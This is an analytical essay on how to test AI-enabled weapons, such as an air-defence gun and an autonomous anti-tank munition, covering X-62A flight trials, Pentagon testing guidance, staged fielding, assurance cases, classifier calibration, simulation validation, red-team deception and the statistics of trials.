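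The X-62A first flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI through an independent control, but never had to during the dogfights.

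Officials would not tell Defense News (2024) how often the AI won. Hefron said the purpose was to show that the team could test such agents safely in air combat. The published record supports that claim but provides little evidence that the agents fight well.

The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, sometimes uploading new AI software in mid-flight. In some earlier tests, engineers switched between the algorithms of two research programmes within minutes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Changing software this quickly helps engineers learn fast. But the agent in the last dogfight was probably quite different from the one that first flew, so the 21 safe flights did not all test the same agent. They are better evidence for what stayed much the same, such as the safety pilots and the gradual build-up of tests.

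In April 2026 the school added a real sensor. An infrared pod on the X-62A tracked a T-38 training jet and fed the data to an agent, which flew the aircraft into position to intercept. The agent completed 27 practice intercepts in eight flights (Defense Daily, *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts*; D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), a press release from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, describes this as a move from simulated target data to a live sensor. It quotes an executive calling the AI reliable but doesn't give the number of attempts. Even 27 successes in 27 attempts would be weak evidence, because an agent that failed one time in ten would have about a 6 per cent chance of doing the same.

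A parallel series of tests tried out another supplier's agent and stronger safety rules to keep the aircraft within limits its users set. The next upgrade will add a new radar, more computing power and modern data links, according to the U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

More than three years after the first AI flights, these tests were still practice engagements with a pilot on board, roughly equivalent to inert range trials. That pace is acceptable for a research aircraft, but a programme planning to take a new autonomous weapon from simulation to unsupervised attack in a year would need to explain why it could go so much faster.

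### What the Pentagon's guidance adds

The guidebook covers *developmental testing*, the tests done during design to find faults and check whether a system meets its specification. It mainly recommends testing in stages, starting with the target detector with its camera, then larger groups of components, and finally the complete weapon. Testers would alternate between large, cheap batches of simulated cases and small numbers of realistic trials, because the possible combinations of weather, terrain, clutter and enemy action can number in the billions or trillions.

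The guidebook suggests concentrating the expensive trials on cases that the cheap ones leave uncertain, since testers learn little from cases that the model always passes or always fails. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it distorts the measured error rate. If half the objects in a trial are burnt-out hulks, chosen because they confuse the classifier, the munition will make more errors than it would in an ordinary stretch of desert. To measure the error rate, the programme needs a separate sample with the expected mix of objects, or a calculation that corrects for the difference.

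Another recommendation is to test the software on stand-ins. A programme might progress from simulated physics to a small drone, then to an aircraft like the X-62A, and finally to the real platform. It could also certify the system for one task at a time, as armed forces do with human trainees, once the system has proved it can do that task. The gun might qualify against single drones months before it qualified against ten at once.

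The guidebook also recommends tracking failures over time and using the trend to predict when a system will be good enough. If three successive releases of the munition had false-engagement rates of 2, 1 and 0.5 per cent, the trend would put the next release at the 0.25 per cent limit. This is a reasonable way to decide when to book a test range, but it cannot replace the trial, particularly since the guidebook warns that most models that predict from trends ignore changes in the environment.

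The guidebook's advice on *runtime assurance*, an onboard monitor that watches the autonomous software during a mission and blocks unsafe actions, is less convincing. It says that weaker evidence is enough for certification if the monitor has been validated. That makes sense for a danger the monitor can measure directly. For example, a monitor that compares the munition's position with the edge of the search area can turn the munition back whatever the classifier does. But a monitor that could distinguish a tractor from a tank would be another classifier, and testers would have to measure its errors too. A good boundary monitor is therefore no reason to relax the 0.25 per cent limit.

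DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers operational testing, is binding on the services, whereas the guidebook is advisory. The manual requires an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the data the developers used. Testers must keep this set from the developers and include situations unlike those in the training data. The manual suggests adding to the set over time but does not require it.

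Under the manual, operational testing "may include" tests of the model by itself but "must include" tests of the model within the complete system. Requiring the full-system tests is right, because the complete system is what will be used in war. But a team short of time could skip the tests of the model alone. If the munition then missed a tank, nobody would know whether the classifier, the camera or the steering was at fault.

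Testers must also measure whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. Programme managers must specify what will trigger new tests after fielding, and test organisations must support ways to detect changes in the incoming data and to go back to an earlier version or a safer mode. The fallbacks in the table are partly based on this requirement.

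The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. The classifiers in the gun and the munition learn from labelled examples, so the manual covers them. It would not cover a reinforcement-learning agent like the one that won the simulated dogfights.

### The case for fielding gradually

The guidebook and the manual treat staging mainly as good engineering. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, argue for gradual deployment on moral grounds. Just war theorists have usually asked when a state may go to war and how it may fight. Regan and Davidovic add that a state must prepare for war in ways that make wrongful killing less likely, which includes rigorously testing its weapons before using them.

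The argument for staged evidence depends on the limits of testing. AI-enabled weapons tend to fail outside the conditions they were built for, and operators may not notice. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible situations, so good results in one environment support only cautious conclusions about another. A state should therefore repeat some tests in each new environment and, in many cases, deploy the weapon only gradually. It should also ask whether a person or a simpler machine would do some of the work better.

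They quote a two-part strategy from Wojton and colleagues (2021). *Graded autonomy* slowly increases the risks a system may take without supervision, as a hospital does with junior doctors. *Limited capability fielding* certifies a few functions first, so that troops can use them while testing continues on the rest. The gun would suit this approach well, because it could help defend the base with an operator selecting each target while evidence for its automatic mode accumulated.

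The comparison with junior doctors has limits. Treating many patients teaches a doctor something about illness that carries over to an unfamiliar case, but a classifier that has correctly labelled thousands of tanks may still fail on the first one with a timber cage. A junior doctor can also ask for help, which the munition can't do without its link.

A more serious objection is that gradual fielding makes the people near the first deployment part of an experiment they never agreed to. The best reply is that each stage should expose them only to errors that someone can still catch, which is why a person should approve every engagement before the force allows automatic fire. This reply is weaker if commanders treat a limited approval as a promise of a wider one. Once a force has bought 5,000 munitions and trained its units to use them, it will be under great pressure to interpret the next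 results favorably.

Regan and Davidovic also worry that states will skip these stages because they fear their rivals already have. They suggest that states publicly describe their testing processes, without revealing technical details, so that others feel less need to rush. This might help among governments that believe one another, but it seems unlikely to slow a country whose cities are under drone attack every night. Such a country would do better with a version of the stages that it can complete in weeks.

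### Where the gun and the munition part

Both weapons can go through the same stages as far as operator approval. The case for going beyond that stage is stronger for the gun, partly because evidence about it is so easy to gather. It can run in shadow operation day and night at the site where it will be used, and air traffic records will show what most of the larger aircraft were. It also has a ready fallback, since an operator can switch back to selecting each target.

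But shadow operation has limits even for the gun. About 6,000 aircraft approach the base each year, so a six-month trial would cover about 3,000 approaches. If the gun never selected one of those aircraft as a target, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an automatic mode that ran all the time would select six friendly aircraft a year. A clean record is therefore not enough by itself, and the base should turn on the automatic mode only during a raid, block the approach path, and have controllers send friendly aircraft elsewhere. With those limits and proof that operators cannot keep up, supervised automatic fire could be justified fairly soon.

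Staging the evidence is harder for the munition because supervised autonomous fire is of little use there. When the link works, an operator can usually look at the picture and approve the strike, and when jamming cuts it, nobody can supervise. The supervised stage could still have some value if a weak link can carry an order to abort but not a clear picture, or if one operator is watching twenty munitions at once, provided that trials show the operator can stop a wrong attack.

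Attacking without a link to the operator would be the largest possible change of condition at the last stage, because it removes the person on whom the earlier results partly depended. A good record of strikes approved by the operator wouldn't justify it. The sponsor would need separate evidence for every safeguard that replaces the operator, as well as approval in both senior reviews.

It may therefore be right for the munition to stop at operator approval. Its supporters will say that this makes it useless where jamming is heaviest, which is where troops need it most. That is a real drawback, but besides a relay aircraft, the sponsor could try a fibre-optic cable. Some drones in Ukraine trail one behind them, and radio jamming can't affect it.

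A munition that will not advance beyond the operator-approval stage should be built without an autonomous mode. Even if switched off, that mode could still make the weapon subject to senior review, and a commander in trouble might switch it on.

### A short assurance case for the munition

An assurance case makes it easier to see whether all this evidence supports the claim. Kapusta and colleagues break the top-level claim into smaller ones and require the programme to decide in advance what evidence each needs and who will accept it. The guidebook adds that the case should include "defeaters" (which appear here as rebuttals), or reasons a claim might be false despite good evidence.

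The case below covers the harder use, in which Release 4.2 attacks without its link. The top-level claim is that Release 4.2 can do this in open desert, in daylight and clear weather, without unacceptable risk.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The munition engages at least 90 per cent of true targets and at most 0.25 per cent of non-targets | The trials used the same release and threshold, and the expected mix of objects | Unseen images, inert flights and shadow flights | An old battlefield would contain more burnt-out hulks than the trials did |
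| It stays inside its search area and stops on time | The boundary and the timer do not depend on the classifier | Flights to the boundary, with deliberate faults | Jamming that cuts the link may also disrupt satellite navigation |
| It searches only where targets are common enough | Commanders launch it only where reconnaissance finds at least five true targets per 100 objects | Exercises in which real staffs choose the areas | The tanks may leave before the munition arrives |
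| It does not attack crews who are surrendering | Commanders use it only where the enemy is still fighting | Recent reports from the front | A crew may surrender after launch, and the classifier cannot tell |

The sponsor can answer the first two rebuttals. Commanders can keep the munition away from old battlefields, or testers can set a separate limit for hulks. Testers can also jam the link and the navigation at the same time to check that the munition abandons its attack when it can no longer determine its position.

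The sponsor can only partly address the concern that the tanks may leave before the munition arrives. A shorter gap between reconnaissance and attack would make this less likely, but a munition that arrived after the tanks had gone could still attack something else. No trial of the classifier would address the concern about surrender.

An operator with a working link could see that the tanks had gone, and might see a crew climbing out with their hands up. The evidence is therefore much stronger for a munition whose operator approves each strike. If the sponsor still wants to operate without the link, the decision-makers can see which risks they would be accepting.

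The programme usually writes its own assurance case, and people who have spent years on a weapon aren't the best at imagining why it might fail. The guidebook also acknowledges that overall confidence in a case is hard to judge when parts of it rest on opinion. An outside team should write the rebuttals, and the programme should not be allowed to delete one without answering it.

The case also has to stay current. Kapusta and colleagues consider assurance valid only while the system stays within its scope and its risks remain acceptable. They call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears. By that standard, timber cages on enemy tanks would require reassessing the evidence in the first row of the table.

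### How the evidence can mislead

Several stages of testing may all miss the same fault. If each of the four stages before fielding had an independent 80 per cent chance of revealing a fault, only one fault in 625 would get past them all, but the chances are rarely independent. For example, some armies build ambulances on the same hulls as their armoured personnel carriers. If the training images contain no such ambulances and there are none at the test range, neither inert trials nor live fire will show whether the system can tell the two apart. The system might encounter one during shadow operation, but an analyst who uses the developers' list of vehicles could label it a valid target and score the simulated strike as a success.

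The gun's trials could have a similar gap. Safety rules on a range may require every friendly aircraft to carry working identification equipment. The gun would then pass all its trials without ever encountering a friendly aircraft that lacked it, a situation that contributed to the loss of the Tornado in 2003. To find such gaps, a programme can list what all its stages have in common, such as the same vehicles, analysts or season. It should then let outsiders design some trials that differ in those respects.

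Programmes can also change the rules after a failure. Suppose a trial presents the munition with 1,900 non-targets and permits one wrong engagement, which would meet the 0.25 per cent limit with 95 per cent confidence. The munition makes three. Someone then argues that two of the three objects it hit were burnt-out hulks, that hitting a hulk harms nobody, and that the munition passes if the hulks aren't counted. The argument may be right, but the programme should have made it before the trial. If it wants to change the rule, it should publish the original failure and run a fresh trial under the new rule.

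Repeating a trial until the weapon passes has much the same effect. Kapusta and colleagues tell developers to keep assessing and improving a system until the responsible people accept the case for it. That is reasonable if the improvements are real. But if an unfit munition has a one-in-twenty chance of passing by luck, it has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. Reviewers should see every attempt, and testers should use new data each time, because developers learn something about the old data from each failure.

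Evidence from a defensive weapon can also be used to support an offensive one without anyone having argued that it applies there. After the gun has shot down 500 drones, its manufacturer might offer the same recognition software for the munition and call it combat-proven. Some of that record would be useful, since it might show that the software doesn't crash in the heat and that the company fixes faults quickly. But it would provide almost no evidence of how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, and the gun had an operator watching it.

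Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, went further. Kohler quotes him as saying that every lesson from the X-62A applies to any task one could give an autonomous system. This is plausible if he meant lessons about how to test, such as building up gradually and keeping an independent way to switch off the AI. It would be wrong if he meant performance, because safely dogfighting an F-16 does not show that an agent can do anything else. Anyone reusing the gun's results for the munition should have to name each result, state which conditions are the same in both uses, and test the ones that differ.

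## Testing recognition models on data and in simulation

In the first stage, testers run the munition's classifier on recorded or simulated images, using an ordinary computer, and count the objects it would have attacked. The score depends heavily on which images they use, so a good score is easy to get.

### A test set the developer has not seen

A drone that circles a parked tractor for a minute, recording 30 frames a second, brings back 1,800 pictures of one tractor on one patch of sand. If the developer shuffles these with its other pictures and sets a fifth aside for testing, the same tractor will appear in both training and testing, and the classifier may pass by having memorised it. Testers should instead keep all pictures of certain vehicles, places and days out of training and use them only for testing. They should also count vehicles, not frames, when working out how much evidence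 they have.

Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which also tells testers to verify that the portions are statistically similar. A test set that resembles the training data can show whether the training worked, but it reveals little about how the model will perform in conditions missing from that data, such as an unfamiliar desert. The department's manual on operational testing therefore adds an independent set, which covers both familiar and unfamiliar situations, to the ordinary test set that developers and testers share. Testers should report the scores for familiar and unfamiliar situations separately, because anyone could raise a combined score by adding familiar pictures.

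The manual allows the independent set to contain real data, synthetic data or both. This is too lenient for the munition, whose main result should come from real pictures taken with the type of camera it carries.

Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that the Pentagon may hold sensitive mission data it cannot share with a company, while the company holds training data the Pentagon cannot see. Secret pictures of enemy tanks, for example, make a good test because the developer can't have trained on them. But without the training data, testers cannot check whether any test images also appear in it or tell which objects are new to the classifier, so the contract should guarantee them access.

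The labels need checking too. Suppose 50 of 10,000 vehicles labelled as non-targets are really tanks that an analyst misidentified. A perfect classifier would engage all 50 and appear to have a false-engagement rate of 0.5 per cent, twice the munition's limit. To measure a rate as low as 0.25 per cent, testers usually need labels from someone who recorded on the ground what each vehicle was.

Official advice on testing these models is recent. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, called knowing what requirements to test AI against a persistent challenge. In 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published a series of frameworks on what a test strategy should consider, including one on testing models. Its website still links to frameworks from the series,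 and the 2025 guidebook devotes a section to them, so newer documents seem to build on them rather than replace them. In February 2025 the guidebook noted that official guidance was still lacking on how to comply with the Pentagon's requirement to validate data.

### Covering the operating envelope

The munition's claim covers open desert in daylight and clear weather, but the sun's height, the camera's angle, the distance, the netting and the colour of the ground can still vary. Four settings for each of these five factors give 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen ones include every pair of settings at least once. This is a simple form of *combinatorial testing*, one of the techniques suggested in the manual. It finds weak spots with few tests, but it can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together, such as a low sun, a steep camera angle and netting.

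A gap in coverage can make a poor classifier look excellent. A preprint, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), examined networks that recognise vehicles in synthetic aperture radar pictures, which an aircraft builds up from echoes as it flies past. One of the two public datasets it used was MSTAR, an older American collection of pictures of military vehicles. When the vehicle and most of its surroundings were blanked out, leaving only a thin frame of ground, a network still named the right type of vehicle 73 per cent of the time, about seven times the rate expected from guessing. The ground revealed the type of vehicle, probably because each type had stood in its own place.

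The other dataset, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), is more varied and includes many civilian vehicles in different kinds of scene. A network was right 96.8 per cent of the time on scenes it had trained on, but only 22.8 per cent of the time on new ones. Using the background alone, it scored 75.6 per cent on the old scenes and 6.9 per cent on the new ones. Removing the background raised the score on new scenes to only 30.8 per cent, so the background had been misleading the network but explains only a small part of the drop. The vehicles themselves may look different to a radar when the ground or the viewing angle changes, and the preprint found that accuracy fell as the gap in viewing angle grew.

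These figures do not transfer directly to the munition. It has a camera and only needs to separate armoured vehicles from everything else, while the second network had to choose among about 40 types. But the munition's testers can copy the experiment. If the classifier still does well with the vehicles blanked out, they should not trust its score.

Choosing a different model may not solve the problem. *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios* (Silva, 2026) tested four model designs on 84,835 pictures from seven Brazilian datasets. Changing the kind of image source affected the results more than changing the design did. The models could still tell the front of a vehicle from the rear fairly reliably, but did much worse at judging whether its colour was clear. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested detectors for landmines lying on the surface and found that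 the ranking of the detectors changed in new surroundings and that larger models did not consistently hold up better. A force that chooses between suppliers by testing their models in familiar surroundings could therefore buy the wrong one.

Smoke, dust and foliage may hide part of a vehicle. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) tests a general-purpose image model under such conditions and measures its robustness as the area under a performance curve. A single number makes models easy to compare, but testers should also look at the curve. Of two classifiers with the same area, one might get steadily worse as netting covers more of a tank, while the other works well until half the tank is hidden and then fails abruptly. The second needs a firm limit on where commanders may use it.

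### Errors that an average hides

Suppose the munition's classifier examines 10,000 non-targets, with these results:

| Non-targets | Number examined | False engagements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vehicles | 9,600 | 9 | 0.09% |
| Farm machines | 400 | 15 | 3.75% |
| All | 10,000 | 24 | 0.24% |

The overall rate is just below the munition's limit of 0.25 per cent. But the classifier would attack about one farm machine in 27, 40 times its rate for ordinary vehicles. If half the non-targets in a search area are farm machines, as they might be beside irrigated fields at harvest, the overall rate rises to about 1.9 per cent. With five true targets among every 100 objects, only 71 per cent of the munition's attacks would be against true targets, compared with about 95 per cent if the overall rate were at the limit.

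The claim also requires 95 per cent confidence, which allows at most 16 errors in 10,000, so this classifier would fail. Even under that limit, a classifier that wrongly engaged six ordinary vehicles and ten farm machines would pass, despite an error rate of 2.5 per cent for farm machines.

Testers should therefore list the groups that have their own error limits before the test, and include farm machines, ambulances and buses among them. The 400 farm machines are enough to reveal a problem this large, since 15 errors put the true error rate somewhere between about 2 and 6 per cent. They are too few to confirm that a classifier is good, because even with no errors the true rate could be as high as 0.75 per cent.

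Dividing the results too finely can also produce false signs of weakness. If testers look at 40 groups, and each has a one-in-20 chance of looking bad by luck, about two will look bad even when the classifier has no particular weakness. When a group that nobody listed beforehand does badly, testers should collect new pictures of it before drawing a conclusion.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is even less informative. If five objects in 100 are targets, a classifier that never labels anything a target is 95 per cent accurate. The Department of Defense gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which is almost perfectly accurate but useless. The department also warns about scores such as F1, which gives equal weight to the detection rate and the positive predictive value. Few commanders would value the two equally, but a programme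 that reports only F1 imposes that weighting on them.

### Whether a score of 0.95 means 95 per cent

A model is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right. A munition with a fixed firing threshold can meet its error limits even if its scores are badly calibrated, because testers measure the errors at that threshold directly. Calibration matters when someone treats the score as a probability. An operator who sees "95%" beside a picture may do this, and a programme does it when it compares the score with the firing threshold C / (B + C).

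To check calibration, testers sort the objects into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share that are really targets. The usual summary, *expected calibration error*, averages these gaps, weighting each band by its number of objects. This average can also mislead. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 objects score near zero, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points. The other 1,000 score about 0.95, but only 80 per cent of them are targets, a gap of 15 points. The expected calibration error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 15, or about 1.6 points, which looks very good even though the scores are 15 points too high in the only band where the munition would fire.

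*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that modern image classifiers tended to be overconfident, and that dividing a model's raw outputs by a single constant before converting them to probabilities corrected much of this. For a model that only separates targets from non-targets, this correction does not change which objects score highest, so it can't help the model tell tractors from tanks. The correction may also fail in new surroundings. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) found that calibration got worse as the data moved further from the training data, even after such a correction.

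Calibration also depends on how common targets are. Suppose the scores are well calibrated on a test set in which half the objects are targets. A score of 0.95 then means odds of 19 to 1 that the object is a target. In a search area with five targets among 100 objects, there is one target for every 19 non-targets, where the test set had one for one. If tanks and non-targets each look the same in both places, the correction is:

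odds in use = odds in the test × (targets per non-target in use / targets per non-target in the test)

This gives 19 × 1/19 = 1, or even odds. An object scored 0.95 therefore has only a 50 per cent chance of being a tank, and an operator who reads the score as near certainty could approve a strike on a tractor.

### Objects the model has never met

The classifier scores every object, including kinds that were not in its training data. A drilling rig, for example, might score highly because it has a long boom and sits on tracks. People outside the programme should choose kinds of object absent from the training data, and testers should measure how often the munition would attack them.

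The number of kinds of unfamiliar object matters more here than the number of pictures. If the outsiders choose 20 kinds and the classifier rejects them all, it could still wrongly accept up to 14 per cent of other unfamiliar kinds, at 95 per cent confidence. That figure assumes the 20 kinds are a random sample of those the munition will encounter, which nobody can guarantee.

Designers can add a rule that rejects any object too unlike the training examples. But a tank with a new type of cage is also unlike those examples, so the rule will make the model miss some real targets. If the detection rate falls from 93 to 89 per cent, the munition no longer achieves its claimed detection rate. Testers should therefore measure both the detection rate and the false-engagement rate with the rule switched on.

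Models can also fail to recognize familiar objects when the picture is poor. The National Academies noted that theory does not yet explain well how models behave on data with noise and gaps, and that their failures are often brittle and hard to predict. Testers should therefore repeat some tests with a dirty lens, missing frames and glare. They can also dim a picture slightly or shift it by a few pixels and check whether the decision changes. If such a small change makes the model classify a tractor as a target, its original correct answer was partly luck.

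### Checking a simulation by its predictions

Simulation can provide scenes that are too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a transport aircraft with failed identification equipment approaching an air-defence gun late in a raid. But the results are useful only if simulated scenes affect the recognition model as real ones would. Agreement with past trials is weak evidence of this, because engineers can adjust the simulated dust, glare and paint until the simulation matches the known results. Predicting the results of a new trial before it is run is much harder, so a correct prediction is stronger evidence.

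The team should first freeze the simulation and the model version. It should then write down its predictions for a set of live runs that nobody has flown, along with how large a difference would count as a failure, and give the document to someone outside the programme. After the flights, an independent analyst compares the predictions with the results. If they don't match, the engineers may repair the simulation, but they must then predict a new set of runs. Some runs should be near the edge of the operating envelope, where a poor simulation is most likely to be wrong.

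The U.S. Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends comparing the spread of the results as well as their average. Suppose a simulation predicts that a munition will recognise a tank at 900 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 100 metres. In flight the average is also 900 metres, so an analyst who compared only the averages would approve the simulation, but the standard deviation is 250 metres. If the munition needs 600 metres to take a second look and break off a mistaken attack, and the distances are normally distributed, the simulation predicts that recognition will come too late about once in 740 attacks. With the spread measured in flight, it would come too late more than once in nine.

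Even a simulation that predicts well is reliable only near the conditions in which someone has checked it. For example, correct predictions in clear air do not show that it will be accurate for a sandstorm. The 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems acknowledges in a footnote that the available methods cannot validate a simulation where there are no live data and the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear, so a small change in conditions may have a large effect. A recognition model can also depend on details that people never notice and that the simulation's designers may have left out. The guidebook adds that tests may miss important failures unless they run the actual software on its intended processors.

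Testing a classifier on simulated pictures is circular if it was also trained on them. A classifier trained on one simulator's tanks may learn that simulator's quirks, and it will then do well on more of the same pictures. The guidebook suggests comparing synthetic with real data using *principal components analysis*, which finds the main ways a set of data varies. If the two sets vary in different ways, something is probably wrong with the synthetic one. If they vary in similar ways, that is weaker evidence that the synthetic data is sound, because nobody knows in advance which features the classifier will rely on.

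Synthetic test sets can also be small. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) used 200 pictures of simulated desert, which is reasonable for exploring a new method. But even if all 200 showed non-targets and a model made no mistakes, its true false-engagement rate could still be 1.5 per cent, six times the munition's limit.

Simulation can reveal specific faults for testers to check on the range, but good simulated results are weak evidence that a system works until live trials support them. CNAS (2024) recommends that test plans explain how the programme will validate its simulations, especially where enemies will try to deceive the system. Deception is particularly hard to simulate because a simulation includes only the tricks its designers thought of.

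### Testing against an enemy who adapts

An enemy may camouflage vehicles or change their appearance, build decoys, and interfere with sensors. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar target recognition, includes jamming and deliberately misleading inputs among the conditions a recogniser should withstand. The manual requires *live-fire evaluation*, which examines how well a weapon works against its targets and survives attack, to cover attempts to deceive the AI and to tamper with its data. Each programme still has to decide who plays the enemy, how freely they can adapt, and what result counts as failure.

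In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test of a system for detecting people. American Marines spent six days helping engineers train it. On the seventh day, the engineers challenged eight Marines to reach the system and touch it without being detected, and all eight succeeded with simple improvised tricks. The test was informal and the system was at an early stage, so the result doesn't show how a mature system would perform. But the Marines trying to evade detection found a weakness in one day that six days of ordinary data had not revealed.

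The people who play the enemy, usually called a *red team*, should include soldiers who know how real units hide and someone who understands image recognition. They should report to someone other than the programme manager, who has a reason to want easy tests. Because the developer knows the model's weaknesses best, it should have to answer the red team's questions, but it should not choose the tests.

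In at least one round, the red team should have a copy of the munition to study, because some munitions will land without exploding and the enemy will recover them. The programme should limit the red team's time and materials rather than give it a list of permitted tricks, which would include only those the programme already expects. The red team should also see the results of each round and try again. Engineers may retrain the model between rounds, but the final result should come from a fixed release that the red team has had time to study. Otherwise the programme will have tested its defences only against tricks that worked on the previous version.

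The officials should set the failing results in advance, since a clever red team will almost always achieve something. For the munition, they might choose these:

| What the red team causes | Likely harm | Result that fails the munition |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores real tanks | A lost opportunity | The detection rate falls below 60 per cent |
| It attacks decoys | A wasted munition, and danger to anyone nearby | It engages more than 30 per cent of decoys |
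| It attacks civilian vehicles | Deaths | The false-engagement rate for them exceeds 0.25 per cent |
| Its camera picture becomes unreliable | Unpredictable | It continues the attack |

Decoys need a separate, looser limit because they are built to look like targets, and hardly any classifier could keep its errors on good ones to 0.25 per cent. But a looser limit can waste munitions. If an area contains five tanks and 20 decoys, munitions that engage 90 per cent of tanks and 30 per cent of decoys would on average engage 4.5 tanks and six decoys. More than half the munitions would be wasted, and a commander might reasonably decide not to send them. The limit for civilian vehicles should not be looser under deception, since a mistake endangers the people in them just as much when the enemy has caused it.

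The gun can waste some ammunition on decoys, provided that enough is left for the real drones. But if the red team gets the automatic mode to select a crewed aircraft as a target even once, the mode should fail the test and stay off until engineers have found the cause and a new round of attempts has not reproduced the error.

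## Live trials and how many are needed

Testers would have to show the munition about 1,200 non-targets without a single wrong selection to support its limit of 0.25 per cent with live trials alone. A classifier can work through 1,200 recorded images in minutes, but in a live trial someone has to find the vehicles, fly over them and record what each one was. For this limit, the number of different vehicles the programme can show the camera matters more than the number of munitions it can afford to fire.

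### Inert trials and live fire

The munition's error rates should come almost entirely from inert trials, because testers can record the classifier selecting a tractor by mistake without destroying the tractor. A reusable drone carrying the munition's camera and computer can examine dozens of vehicles in one flight. Missile programmes do something similar with *captive-carry* flights, in which an aircraft carries the missile with its seeker switched on but does not release it.

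Live fire tests the rest of the engagement. If an anti-tank munition's target selection, flight to the target and warhead each work 95 per cent of the time, about 86 per cent of its attacks will succeed, provided that no step interferes with the next. A steep dive, for example, might blur the image that the munition steers by, and only a real dive would reveal this. A few dozen shots will probably expose a common fault of this kind, but they cannot measure how often a rare one occurs.

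### Engineers' trials and soldiers' trials

A developmental trial of the munition helps engineers explain errors. They might park one tractor on a surveyed spot, clean the lens, and make 20 passes that differ only in height. If the munition selects the tractor on the lowest passes, they know to look for a fault related to height. An operational trial gives a better estimate of how often errors will happen in war, because a tired crew launches the munition before dawn against an opposing unit that moves and hides. If the crew enters the wrong search area, it has failed the trial even if the classifier works perfectly.

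According to *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of the National Academies' report on testing AI, the US Air Force has traditionally run developmental and operational testing as separate phases. A system moves to operational testing after it passes developmental testing, and goes back if it fails. The chapter concludes that this worked well for most weapons for 70 years but does not work for AI, because engineers have to keep retraining a model as conditions change. If every retrained model had to complete both phases, the enemy would usually have changed its camouflage again before a unit received the model.

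The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, also wants less separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for "more extreme measures" to reduce or even eliminate the divisions. Sharing data makes sense when live trials are scarce. But runs in which an engineer adjusted the camera should not count towards the error rate for soldiers using the system, and independent testers should still decide which trials count.

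### Counting error-free trials

Suppose a weapon's true error rate is p and its trials are independent, so that one result does not affect the chance of another. The chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. For 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent. Setting it equal to 5 per cent and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

ReliaSoft, a maker of reliability software, applies the same binomial reasoning to missiles and other devices that work only once. Rounded up, the results are:

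| Limit on the error rate | No errors, 95% confidence | One error, 95% confidence | No errors, 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 16 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 80 |
| 0.25% | 1,197 | 1,896 | 643 |

The munition must also engage at least 90 per cent of true targets, and engaging 29 tanks in a row would support that claim. Showing that it meets the limit on false engagements takes about 40 times as many trials. Splitting the trial budget evenly between tanks and tractors will therefore produce far more evidence than the programme needs about detection and far too little about false engagements.

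The last column shows how much a lower standard of confidence reduces the number of trials needed. American reliability tests often use a lower standard. The STAT T&E COE (2013), a centre that advises Pentagon programmes on statistics, gives the example of a hypothetical drone that must average 100 hours between failures. Under the "three times rule", testers run it for 300 hours and allow one failure, which supports the requirement with 80 per cent confidence. That level of confidence may be reasonable for engine failures on a surveillance drone. For wrong strikes, it would mean accepting a one-in-five chance of passing a munition whose error rate is exactly at the limit.

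A test that allows no errors also fails many good weapons. A munition with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent is well inside the limit, yet it would have only a 30 per cent chance of completing 1,197 trials without an error. If the plan instead allowed six errors in about 4,740 trials, the confidence would still be 95 per cent and the same munition would pass about 80 per cent of the time. The larger trial protects both the sponsor and the public, because people running a programme that fails a sound weapon will be tempted to explain the failure away.

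### Forty vehicles seen thirty times

The formula counts independent trials, and repeated looks at one vehicle are not independent. If a particular tractor's boom resembles a gun barrel, it will probably fool the classifier on many passes, while a plain lorry may never fool it. Suppose testers have 40 vehicles and look at each 30 times, which makes 1,200 looks. The equivalent number of independent looks is roughly:

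looks in total / (1 + (looks per vehicle − 1) × correlation)

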